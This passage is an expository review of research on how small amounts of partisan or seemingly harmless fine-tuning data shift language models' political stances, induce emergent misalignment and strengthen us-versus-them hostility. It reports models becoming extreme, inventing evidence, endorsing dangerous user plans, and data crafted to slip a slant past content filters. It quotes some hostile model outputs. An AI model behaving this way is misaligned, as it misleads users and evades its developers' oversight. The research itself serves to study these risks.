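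In a last variation, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan pairs into about 52,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. The partisan pairs were only about 2% of the mixture but still shifted the model substantially. People who train on data from outside contributors could miss a share this small, since if they read 50 examples at random, they would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no partisan ones. The experiment diluted the partisan pairs without reducing their number, so it doesn't show that 2% of a much smaller training set would have the same effect.

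### Five positions instead of two camps

Parties need finer distinctions than left and right. A moderate conservative party does not want a chatbot that makes its more radical rival's promises. Paschalides and colleagues tried to train models for five American positions, which they called progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right.

They placed politicians on this scale according to the bills they had co-sponsored, assuming that politicians who back the same bills hold similar views. They then trained three small open models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two stages. A model first learned a broad political side, partly by filling in gaps in party manifestos, and then learned a narrower position from politicians' answers and from exercises in ranking five statements.

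Fine-tuning separated distant positions well but left neighbouring ones close together. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centre models were an average of 2.4 points apart when the researchers only told them which position to take, and 7.4 points apart after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing models were about one point apart, and the two right-wing models just under two. Neither of these gaps was statistically significant.

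Fine-tuning gave mixed results in a simulation of Congress, in which researchers had each model decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills and compared its choices with those of real members. When Mistral was only told to be left-wing, it came out further left than every real member of the left-wing group, and fine-tuning brought it close to that group's average. But fine-tuning pushed the right-wing version of Phi-2 further from the members it was meant to resemble. Training a model to take a side is evidently easier than training it to keep to a particular position within that side.

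Once a model had been fine-tuned, also naming the position in the instructions added little. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works much better than instructions, but their comparison put instructions at a disadvantage because the models without fine-tuning were base models. In Rozado's quizzes, base models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models. A chat model with good instructions might have done better.

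The researchers also began every training task with the same instruction, which described the model as "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology" and told it never to deviate. This trains a model to be stubborn as well as to hold a set of positions. A party that wants an assistant that can admit bad news about the party's childcare plan should leave out such an instruction.

### Training on forum comments

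A model fine-tuned on unedited posts learns how people argue online. For *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues collected comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, including r/Republican, r/conspiracy and r/JoeRogan. They used low-rank adaptation to train Llama 2 7B to write replies to the comments. The communities did not share a party, so the model learned to sound like a participant in whichever discussion it was in, which is closer to adopting a persona than to following a party line.

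Sixteen people then rated how human the replies to ten comments seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The fine-tuned model scored 3.87 when it also had instructions naming the community and the post, while the real replies scored 3.71. With so few raters and comments, the difference could easily be chance, so the result supports only the conclusion that the raters could not reliably tell the model's replies from people's.

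The most provocative replies, at 4.03, came from the original model with instructions and no fine-tuning. Those instructions called for "engaging, thought-provoking" replies, which may have been enough to make them provocative. Pazzaglia and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model became more extreme when the discussion was already polarised, but they give no numbers. Their description of the training is also unreliable, because they list one graphics card in one place and eight in another, and give two different learning rates.

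### Why so little data is enough

The model probably learned what Republicans and Democrats believe about taxes, guns and immigration during pretraining, since a hundred short answers are too few to teach it that. Fine-tuning probably mainly changes which party's positions its answers reflect.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for this knowledge inside Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As the model reads a text, each of its 32 layers represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed it 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and used a standard statistical method to look for a set of weights, called a direction, that would make the weighted sum of these numbers high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones. No direction separated the parties well in the earliest layers, but one did from about the middle of the model onwards.

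At layer 18 the direction had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.945. This is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On tweets not used to calculate the weights, the AUC was 0.935. The model did much worse when Tam asked it which party a tweet came from, answering correctly 64.4% of the time, so much of the information inside the model evidently doesn't reach its answers.

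A direction that separates texts might not influence what the model writes, so Tam changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model completed 150 political and cultural prompts. When Tam pushed them in the Democratic direction, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, and when the push was Republican, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". The push also changed the model's advice on where to live, from cities such as Portland and Seattle to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but did not change its answers to questions about home energy.

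Removing the direction worked less well. It turned a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a bland biography, but the model gave a conservative answer on "Medicare for All" and left-leaning answers to some other prompts. Some pushes also had the wrong effect. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the model criticised the idea when pushed to the left and defended its legality when pushed to the right.

The pushes also made the model invent evidence, including a quotation, attributed to a Republican congressman, that contained a made-up tax figure. The model may have picked up this partisan fault along with the partisan position, but removing the direction also produced a fake newspaper byline, so any disturbance to a small model may cause fabrications. Pushing the model equally hard in a random direction would help to show which explanation is right.

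In a second paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the chat model with its base model. The base model readily produced partisan text, and continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model gave a neutral description. Tam concludes that later training left the partisan knowledge in place but cut most of its connection to the output. If so, fine-tuning on a few partisan examples only has to restore that connection. Examples on different subjects would all push the model the same way, so their effects would add up and spread to subjects the examples didn't cover. This might also help explain why even non-political training data can change a model's political answers.

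This explanation fits the results of Chen and colleagues, but nobody has tested it directly. Tam did not fine-tune the model. A direct test would check whether fine-tuning on 100 partisan answers moves a model's internal activity along the direction Tam found. That direction may measure more than politics. Nearly all of the chat model's answers scored on the Republican side, although they read as balanced, and Tam traced part of this to a formal style with numbered points that was more common in Republican tweets.

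Both papers also examine a single small model that Meta last updated in 2024, and larger models may store partisanship differently. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from other models. It measured the stances of seven models in 14 languages and found that changing the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, could shift political answers without fine-tuning.

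## How training on one political subject changes answers on others

Chen and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's views on the economy by training it on answers about race, but those answers were openly political. Graham and colleagues tested whether drier material on a narrower subject would have a similar effect. They call this effect ideological generalisation, meaning that a political stance spreads from the subject a model is trained on to subjects absent from its training. A party that trains a chatbot only on its tax policy might be pleased if the chatbot also gave the party's line on crime, but less pleased if it picked up views that the party rejects.

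### Two hundred answers about economics

The researchers wrote 200 technical questions, such as "What determines the optimal tax base for revenue collection?" They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, and told it to use dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and culture-war subjects. On the tax base, the right-leaning answer favoured taxing consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favoured taxing capital and wealth, because the richest people hold so much of both. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and named the three models Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

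They then asked the models about other subjects. An LLM judge gave each answer a lean score from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left), and the researchers averaged the scores of repeated answers to the same question. The shift measures the difference that training made:

shift = mean lean score after training − mean lean score before training

A negative shift is a move to the right. On criminal justice, for example, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.65 before training, and Econ-Right's shift of −0.32 took it to about 0.33, from mildly left to mildly right. Across subjects absent from the training, the average shift was −0.186 for Econ-Right and +0.168 for Econ-Left. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.58 across ten political and cultural subjects. From that starting point, the average shifts would take Econ-Right to about 0.39 and Econ-Left to about 0.75.

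Graham and colleagues also measure breadth, the range of subjects on which the shift is clearly different from zero. Econ-Right and Econ-Left both shifted on all ten subjects, including the environment (−0.25 and +0.17) and cultural taste (−0.13 and +0.20). They shifted less on everyday matters such as food, and hardly at all on a control set of questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

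GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it was scoring copies of itself. But three other judges, including models from Anthropic and Google, produced almost the same pattern of shifts. In another test, which needed no judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%. These results make the effect on GPT-4.1 hard to dismiss. Its exact size is less certain, because the margins of error account for differences between questions but not between repeated training runs.

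### Workplace advice and country music

A company could cause the same kind of shift without any political purpose. The researchers trained one model on about 50 answers to managers' questions about hiring, performance reviews and office attendance. The answers read like a consultant's advice, but they tended to blame problems on unfair systems and side with the affected employee. The average shift was +0.152, or 90% of Econ-Left's +0.168. Training on 62 practical answers about business and finance, in right-leaning and left-leaning versions, produced about three-quarters of the shift from the academic answers. Because such data look harmless, someone could also use them to get a political slant past a content filter.

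Training on musical taste also shifted models' political answers. One model was trained on 100 short answers favoring country music, and another on answers favoring pop, indie and hip-hop. When asked what to play for children, the country model recommended Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy". On criminal justice, the country model's answers shifted by −0.30 and the other model's by +0.20.

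In a German voting-advice test, these models were far from following any particular party. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens. The country-music model, whose training never mentioned Germany, agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. Econ-Right, which had learned right-leaning economics directly, still agreed most with the Greens. Training on one subject can evidently push a model in a political direction, but it is hard to control where the model ends up. Paschalides and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate neighbouring positions.

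Sometimes even the direction of the change is unpredictable. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* predicted that a model trained to prefer coastal teams would become more liberal and one trained to prefer southern teams more conservative, but the two models changed in similar ways. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. Each training answer was only the name of a team, so the models may mainly have learned to state opinions where the original declined to. They also became less coherent, and some of their radical answers may have been noise.

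### Weaker results

Econ-Balanced also moved to the right, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. A simpler possibility is that the model moved towards the middle, since its score fell from 0.58 to about 0.53, closer to the neutral score of 0.5.

The balanced model is arguably a better baseline than the original model, because it went through the same kind of training on the same questions. Using it as the baseline changes Econ-Right's shift over the ten subjects from about −0.20 to about −0.15, and Econ-Left's from about +0.20 to about +0.25.

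This matters more for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google on which the researchers repeated the experiment. Training on right-leaning answers about economics shifted Gemma by −0.039, left-leaning answers by +0.087 and balanced answers by −0.060. The balanced answers moved it further right than the right-leaning ones did, so on this measure only the left-leaning answers clearly had a political effect of their own. When Gemma had to choose between two options, right-leaning training did have the larger effect. But the right-leaning option always came first, and the tests on GPT-4.1 showed that this order exaggerates shifts to the right.

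The effect also looked small on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The researchers scored each model by how similar its answers were to those of American Democrats, minus how similar they were to those of Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 scored +0.047, Econ-Right +0.008 and Econ-Left +0.072. Many of the questions concern subjects on which the parties differ little, such as automation, which leaves little room for a shift. The gap between Econ-Left and Econ-Right was wider on guns in the 2020 survey, where they scored +0.21 and −0.03.

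### Training compared with examples in the instructions

A party could instead put a few example answers in the model's instructions without training it, which is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They define amplification as the trained model's shift minus the prompted model's shift.

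On new economics questions, prompting shifted the right-leaning answers nearly as much as training did (−0.21 versus −0.26). On other subjects, the two methods had different effects. In one comparison on criminal justice, Econ-Right shifted right, by −0.31, while the prompted model shifted slightly left, by +0.11. The amplification, which is the trained model's shift minus the prompted model's, was −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42.

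For the left-leaning answers, prompting and training shifted the model's views on criminal justice almost equally, by +0.19 and +0.18. On history before 1900, training had the larger effect, at +0.22 against +0.12 for prompting. The evidence that training shifts a model further than prompting is therefore much stronger for the right-leaning answers. The comparison also favours training, because the trained models saw 200 examples and the prompted ones only five.

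### Extreme answers

The researchers next wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as racism and antisemitism, and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
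| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Left-leaning workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Advertising for food supplements | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Food safety, accurate and scientific | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means that an answer rejects the extreme premise with only a brief explanation, so the average answer from the economics models was still a refusal. But some individual answers were worse. When asked for the strongest case for violent revolution, Econ-Left argued that real redistribution of power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. A chattier version of Econ-Right attributed most of the gap in test scores between Black and white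 people to genes. These prompts were leading, but Econ-Right also played down discrimination when answering an open question about Black people.

The clearest evidence of how often this happens comes from models trained on human-written text. The researchers collected 147 questions and answers from three right-leaning American think tanks and 92 from two left-leaning ones. The original GPT-4.1 gave highly extreme answers (scored 0.7 or above) to 0.4% of the prompts, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on the right-leaning text and 5.1% for the one trained on the left-leaning text. The prompts were written to provoke such answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer of them.

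The results in the table are mixed on whether partisan training does more harm than equally narrow apolitical training. Training on accurate food-safety advice barely raised the scores, so narrow fine-tuning does not always make a model extreme. But training on supplement advertising, which has no political content, raised them about as much as training on right-leaning economics did. Econ-Right also did slightly worse on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, which would be surprising if it had simply learned the vices of the right. Some of the increase probably occurred because training made the model generally less resistant to leading questions.

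Some of the change looks partisan. The workplace-advice model became more extreme only on the left-wing prompts, while the country-music model's shift was far larger on the right-wing prompts than on the left-wing ones. In a second run of the right-wing prompts, with more answers per prompt, Econ-Right scored 0.40, the balanced model 0.29 and the original model 0.14.

The food-safety models also show that the tone of training text can do damage even when the facts are right. One model was trained on accurate answers written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The researchers gave it 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping insulin, and scored how firmly it objected. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the original model. The model trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10, but it also got much worse at school mathematics,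 which suggests wider damage. A chatbot that a party trains to sound warm and affirming to its supporters might likewise agree with them too readily.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers had already found a similar spread from training data that was harmful in itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples is called emergent misalignment.

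Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes how much the reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, because they had picked the eight for showing interesting behaviour.

In a control experiment, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so learning to write code was not the cause. Betley and colleagues also kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, which suggests that it depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

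Betley and colleagues later showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) that harmless data can also have broad effects. They trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. This is closer to training on a party line than the insecure code experiment is, because nothing in the training text was harmful.

A party line might include falsehoods. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its beliefs can cause misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to math problems made models more "evil". If this carries over to politics, training a chatbot to insist that a failed childcare scheme succeeded would be riskier than training it to argue that childcare should be free.

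### Does the model infer a character?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior, but that learning to behave badly in general is more stable and efficient. It also reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict that narrow training would have this broader effect. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for it, which have different implications for what a party should do.

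One explanation is that the model infers a persona from its training answers. In pretraining, it learned what kinds of people write what kinds of text, so careless or malicious answers are evidence of a careless or malicious author, and the model then writes as that author on every subject. On this view, a model trained to follow a party line will take on the character that its training answers suggest. Answers in the voice of a furious activist would also make the model hostile, while the same positions in the voice of a civil servant would be safer.

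The security-course control and experiments on models' internal activity both support this explanation. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference during fine-tuning on harmful examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so the blocking may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

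Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of person wrote the data, because someone who gives bad advice on medicine, money and sport is more likely to be bad in general than someone who gives bad advice on only one of them. A party programme covers many subjects, so answers based on it might suggest a character more strongly than the same number of answers about tax alone.

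Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar evidence in four open models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they could make a normal model misaligned or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment even in models without safety training, so it can't be explained simply by models forgetting that training.

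The political evidence for this explanation is weaker. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's ordinary friendly tone but kept every argument, the shift over ten subjects fell from about −0.20 to −0.13 on the right and from +0.20 to +0.16 on the left. The tone mattered, but most of the shift came from the arguments. Another of their models, trained to sound like a snobbish lover of classical music, moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment, as a professor with those tastes plausibly might. But the sports experiment counts against the explanation, because fans from different regions should have produced different politics. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course control's effect in the Qwen model's ordinary answers, where the supposedly harmless version did slightly worse.

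### Do related ideas overlap inside the model?

Training on one political subject may change a model's answers on others without the model taking on a character. A model represents far more concepts, or features, than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that training which strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to their similarity. Suppose the directions for "cut taxes" and "longer prison sentences" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Training that moves the model 1 unit along the tax direction then also moves it 0.3 units along the prison direction, even if no training example mentions prisons.

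Training a model on one political position should also move it towards the views that usually accompany that position in pretraining text. If that text often links tax cuts with harsh sentencing, training the model to support one should also increase its support for the other. If the text also links them with contempt for opponents, the model should pick up some contempt too, however polite the training answers are. A party with an unusual mix of views, such as high welfare spending and low immigration, would have to train on both subjects, because training on only one would pull the model towards the more common combination.

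Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found neurons (individual internal units) that affect a model's answers across political subjects. They used Chen and colleagues' data to train left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small models, one subject at a time, and looked for neurons that behaved differently in the two copies. About 4% of neurons differed for all six subjects. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right on every subject. Neurons that differed for only one subject mostly affected answers on that subject.

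The researchers then froze the general neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the spread from training on crime from 0.847 to 0.433 on their measure, but the spread from training on science fell only from 0.547 to 0.505. Averaged over the six subjects, the spread fell by about a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. So the general neurons account for part of the spread, but most of it remained when they were frozen. The result also fits the persona explanation, since the model might use those neurons to represent a conservative speaker.

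Graham and colleagues asked models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original GPT-4.1 chose right, clockwise, starboard or east 47% of the time, Econ-Right 54% and Econ-Left 42%. This odd result is easier to explain by overlap than by a conservative character, which would have no reason to prefer one physical direction. The political and physical meanings of "right" could easily share some of their representation.

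### Does the effect follow similarity to the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They used six models, four harmful training sets and 822 test questions from real chatbot conversations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training questions. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the same direction.

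After fine-tuning, the closer questions got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. This figure comes from averages over groups of questions, which smooth out noise and make the relationship look tighter than it is for single questions. Still, the correlation before fine-tuning was only −0.07.

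Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The instructed models' harmful answers had no consistent relation to distance. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. The comparison rules out a complete change of character, but a model might still take on a persona more strongly in situations that resemble its training.

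The form of the data matters as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues turned harmful advice into computer code with the same content, it caused about half as much misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, while questions and answers made from the same content did. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a similar limit in models trained to pick the answers that Americans gave in surveys. Training on one topic brought the answers they picked closer to public opinion on nearly all the others, but their free-form answers did not noticeably change.

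Similarity would be the most convenient explanation for a party, because the developer could measure the distances between subjects before training and see where unwanted changes were likely. A chatbot trained on childcare policy would change most on other policy questions and hardly at all on recipes. The small shifts on hobbies in Graham and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, but the music results fit less well. Training on country music moved the model by −0.30 on criminal justice but only −0.07 on leisure and aesthetics, which is much closer to music. The explanation could still be right, because questions about leisure leave less room for a political lean, and subjects that seem far apart to people may be close inside a model. But nobody has measured those distances for the political models.

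### Does the harm come from too much training?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) offer a more hopeful account in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which a model learns its task first and becomes misaligned only if training continues. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. For each, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to cancel out any harm from fine-tuning in general. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs.

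The researchers also tested versions of the models saved during training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. If partisan vices also appear late in training, a developer could stop once the chatbot had learned the party's positions and avoid most of the hostility or dishonesty.

Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and the harm appeared when they had learned only 39% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because reckless advice to patients is already a kind of harm, and so is close in meaning to other kinds, whereas insecure code is only indirectly connected to violence or deceit. By the same reasoning, a model might be able to learn dry answers about tax without also learning hostility to opponents, but this would not be possible with answers that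 accuse opponents of ruining the country.

The link with size may explain some of the uneven political results. Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, shifted less than GPT-4.1, and Llama 2 7B was less consistent than GPT-3.5 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But these models differ in many other ways.

Too much training is a poor explanation for why political positions spread from one subject to others. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma for either four or eight passes through the economics answers. The shift on the right was −0.035 after four passes and −0.039 after eight, and the shift on the left was +0.073 after four and +0.087 after eight. Most of the shift had therefore happened by the halfway point. Extreme answers might still appear later than the change in positions, just as misalignment appeared after models had learned to write insecure code, but nobody has tested a partisan model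 at intervals during training.

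## Hostility to the other side and biased reasoning in partisan models

Graham and colleagues got their extreme answers from prompts written to provoke them. A milder test for hostility is to have a model finish a sentence that begins "We are" or "They are". Ingroup solidarity means speaking more warmly of "us" than of "them", and outgroup hostility means speaking more negatively of "them" than of "us". People show both very easily. In psychology experiments, they favour their own group even when its members share only a preference for the painter Klee over Kandinsky.

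### How models finish "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They collected 2,000 sentences from each model, beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could continue those two words without a longer prompt, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Chat models mostly needed a longer prompt and tended to show less of both.

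Nobody had trained these models to take a side. The researchers found the same bias in four large collections of web text of the kind developers use for pretraining, and the level of bias in most of the models was statistically indistinguishable from the average in that text. A base model evidently learns an "us and them" bias from ordinary writing, before any training on a party line.

The measure is crude because it scores the tone of a sentence rather than the attitude it expresses. "They are starving" counts as negative although it may express sympathy, and one model's apology to customers ("We are also sorry for all the inconvenience") counted as negative about "us". Ten other ways of scoring the sentences gave broadly similar results, but none would solve this problem.

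Hu and colleagues also found the bias in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, where the chatbot's sentences showed both solidarity and hostility, though less than the users' sentences did. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar gaps in Chinese. Fine-tuning those models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in tone, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent.

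### What partisan tweets added

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of being negative were 83% higher for sentences beginning "They are" than for those beginning "We are". After fine-tuning, they were 550% higher. The odds of being positive were higher for "We are" sentences, by 86% before fine-tuning and 361% after.

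These percentages refer to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Odds 83% higher are 0.25 × 1.83, or about 0.46, which converts back to a probability of 0.46/1.46, or 31%. Odds 550% higher are 0.25 × 6.5, or about 1.63, which gives 62%. In this example, fine-tuning therefore doubles the share of negative sentences about "them", from 31% to 62%, which is a large effect. Reading "550% more likely" as a statement about probability would instead give 20% × 6.5, or 130%, which is impossible.

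The smallest GPT-2 model, after training on Republican tweets, wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The Democratic version wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters." Hostility also increased in the BLOOMZ models, even though they had shown none at first. Solidarity rose because sentences about "us" lost less positivity than sentences about "them", but both became less positive after fine-tuning.

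This result is old and comes from old models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. The models were not chatbots, and the later training that turns a model into a chatbot reduces the bias. Hu and colleagues compared the partisan models with the same models before fine-tuning, but not with copies trained on non-political tweets, so some of the increase may reflect how people write on Twitter rather than how partisans write.

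### Removing the hostile sentences

If a model learns hostility from hostile sentences, deleting those sentences should prevent it. To test this, Hu and colleagues searched the tweets for sentences with words such as "we" or "they" and scored each sentence's tone with a word list. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on versions of the data with less praise of "us", less criticism of "them", or less of both.

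Deleting half of these sentences made little difference. Deleting all the praise or all the criticism reduced the bias further. Deleting both brought it back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and solidarity almost disappeared. So a developer who cleans partisan text needs to remove nearly all such sentences.

Deleting praise of one's own group from the training data reduces measured hostility to the other side. Hu and colleagues suggest that work on reducing polarisation has neglected the part played by such praise. But the drop may partly reflect how hostility is measured. Both measures compare "them" with "us", so a model that has seen less praise of "us" will write more negative sentences about "us", and the gap will narrow even if its sentences about "them" are no more positive.

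The result is encouraging for a party, because the model became about as mild as before while still training on partisans' tweets. But the researchers deleted exactly the kind of sentence that their test measures, so a model trained on the remaining tweets could still be abusive about opponents by name. They also did not check whether the model still held the party's positions. If the deleted sentences contained most of the political content, the model may have been mild because it was no longer very partisan.

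As with GPT-4chan, the original tweets contained hostility as well as political positions, so the rise to 550% cannot show that positions alone make a model hostile. The deletion test suggests that the hostile sentences were the main cause. A more direct test would train a current chat model on a party's positions in polite language, as Graham and colleagues did with economics, and then see how it finishes "They are".

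### Looking for the bias inside the network

A developer might prefer to leave the training text alone and remove the bias from the finished model. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, tried to locate the bias in two GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3 8B. Each model consists of many small parts that pass numbers to one another through between 32,000 and 811,000 connections. The researchers gave each model prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and measured how much more likely the next word was to be happy than unhappy. They then replaced "liberals" with the meaningless "abc" and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference.

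A small share of the connections, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the estimated effect. When the researchers swapped the numbers on the top 1% of connections for those from the "abc" prompt, the bias fell by between 3% in the smaller GPT-2 and 36% in Llama 3. Swapping a random 1% had a quarter to a half of that effect. So the method found connections that matter, but most of the bias remained after the swap.

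The swap also badly damaged the models' command of language. Llama 2's score on a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage fell by 64%. Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability. But swapping random connections lowered the same score by 66%, so the damage may only show that swapping connections is a crude way to change any part of a model. The researchers recommend trying gentler methods, such as slightly adjusting a model's internal activity or changing its training.

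The connections behind warmth towards "us" and those behind negativity towards "them" overlapped by 76% in the smaller GPT-2, but by only 33% in Llama 3. If that separation holds in larger models, developers might be able to train a chatbot to express pride in its party without hostility to others. However, fine-tuning changed which connections were most important. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on the works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the prompts, only 2% of its most important connections for ingroup warmth still ranked among the most important. A developer who located the bias in a base model would have to look for it again after every round of training.

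### Models that play partisans exaggerate them

The experiments so far measured a general "us" and "them", but a party's chatbot will often have a specific persona, and models tend to exaggerate such roles. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 American election. Each model replied to the same posts as the real user, so the researchers could compare the replies directly. The model received only a number for the user's political leaning in one version, and the user's biography and 30 past tweets in the other.

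The number alone had little consistent effect. When imitating Republicans, DeepSeek's larger model wrote recognisably Republican replies about 45% of the time, rising to 95% with past tweets. But the tweets also made it treat neutral users as partisans, and the share of neutral replies it wrote for them fell from 71% to 13%.

The tweets also brought out other faults. About 5% of the real replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote toxic replies less often than real users did, but Google's models wrote them more often when given past tweets. Most models' replies tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet they had seen from the same user, and those from Google's models were often at least as toxic as the worst one, so the models were not simply copying. The models also overused markers of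 political identity. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 15 times as often.

All the sample tweets were about politics, and the prompt told the models to let the user's ideology guide them. A person who is calm about most things may have looked like a fanatic in such a sample. This might explain why the models lost their neutrality, but it explains less well why their replies were ruder than the sample tweets.

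### Which details do the damage

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, removed details from personas one at a time to see which ones cause the exaggeration. They built the personas from people's answers to a large 2020 American election survey. A typical persona included the person's age, job, hobbies and main political concerns, then three kinds of partisan detail: a party identity ("You are a strong Democrat"), a past vote, and lists of people and groups that the persona loves or hates. A group went on the hate list if the person had rated it 10 or lower out of 100.

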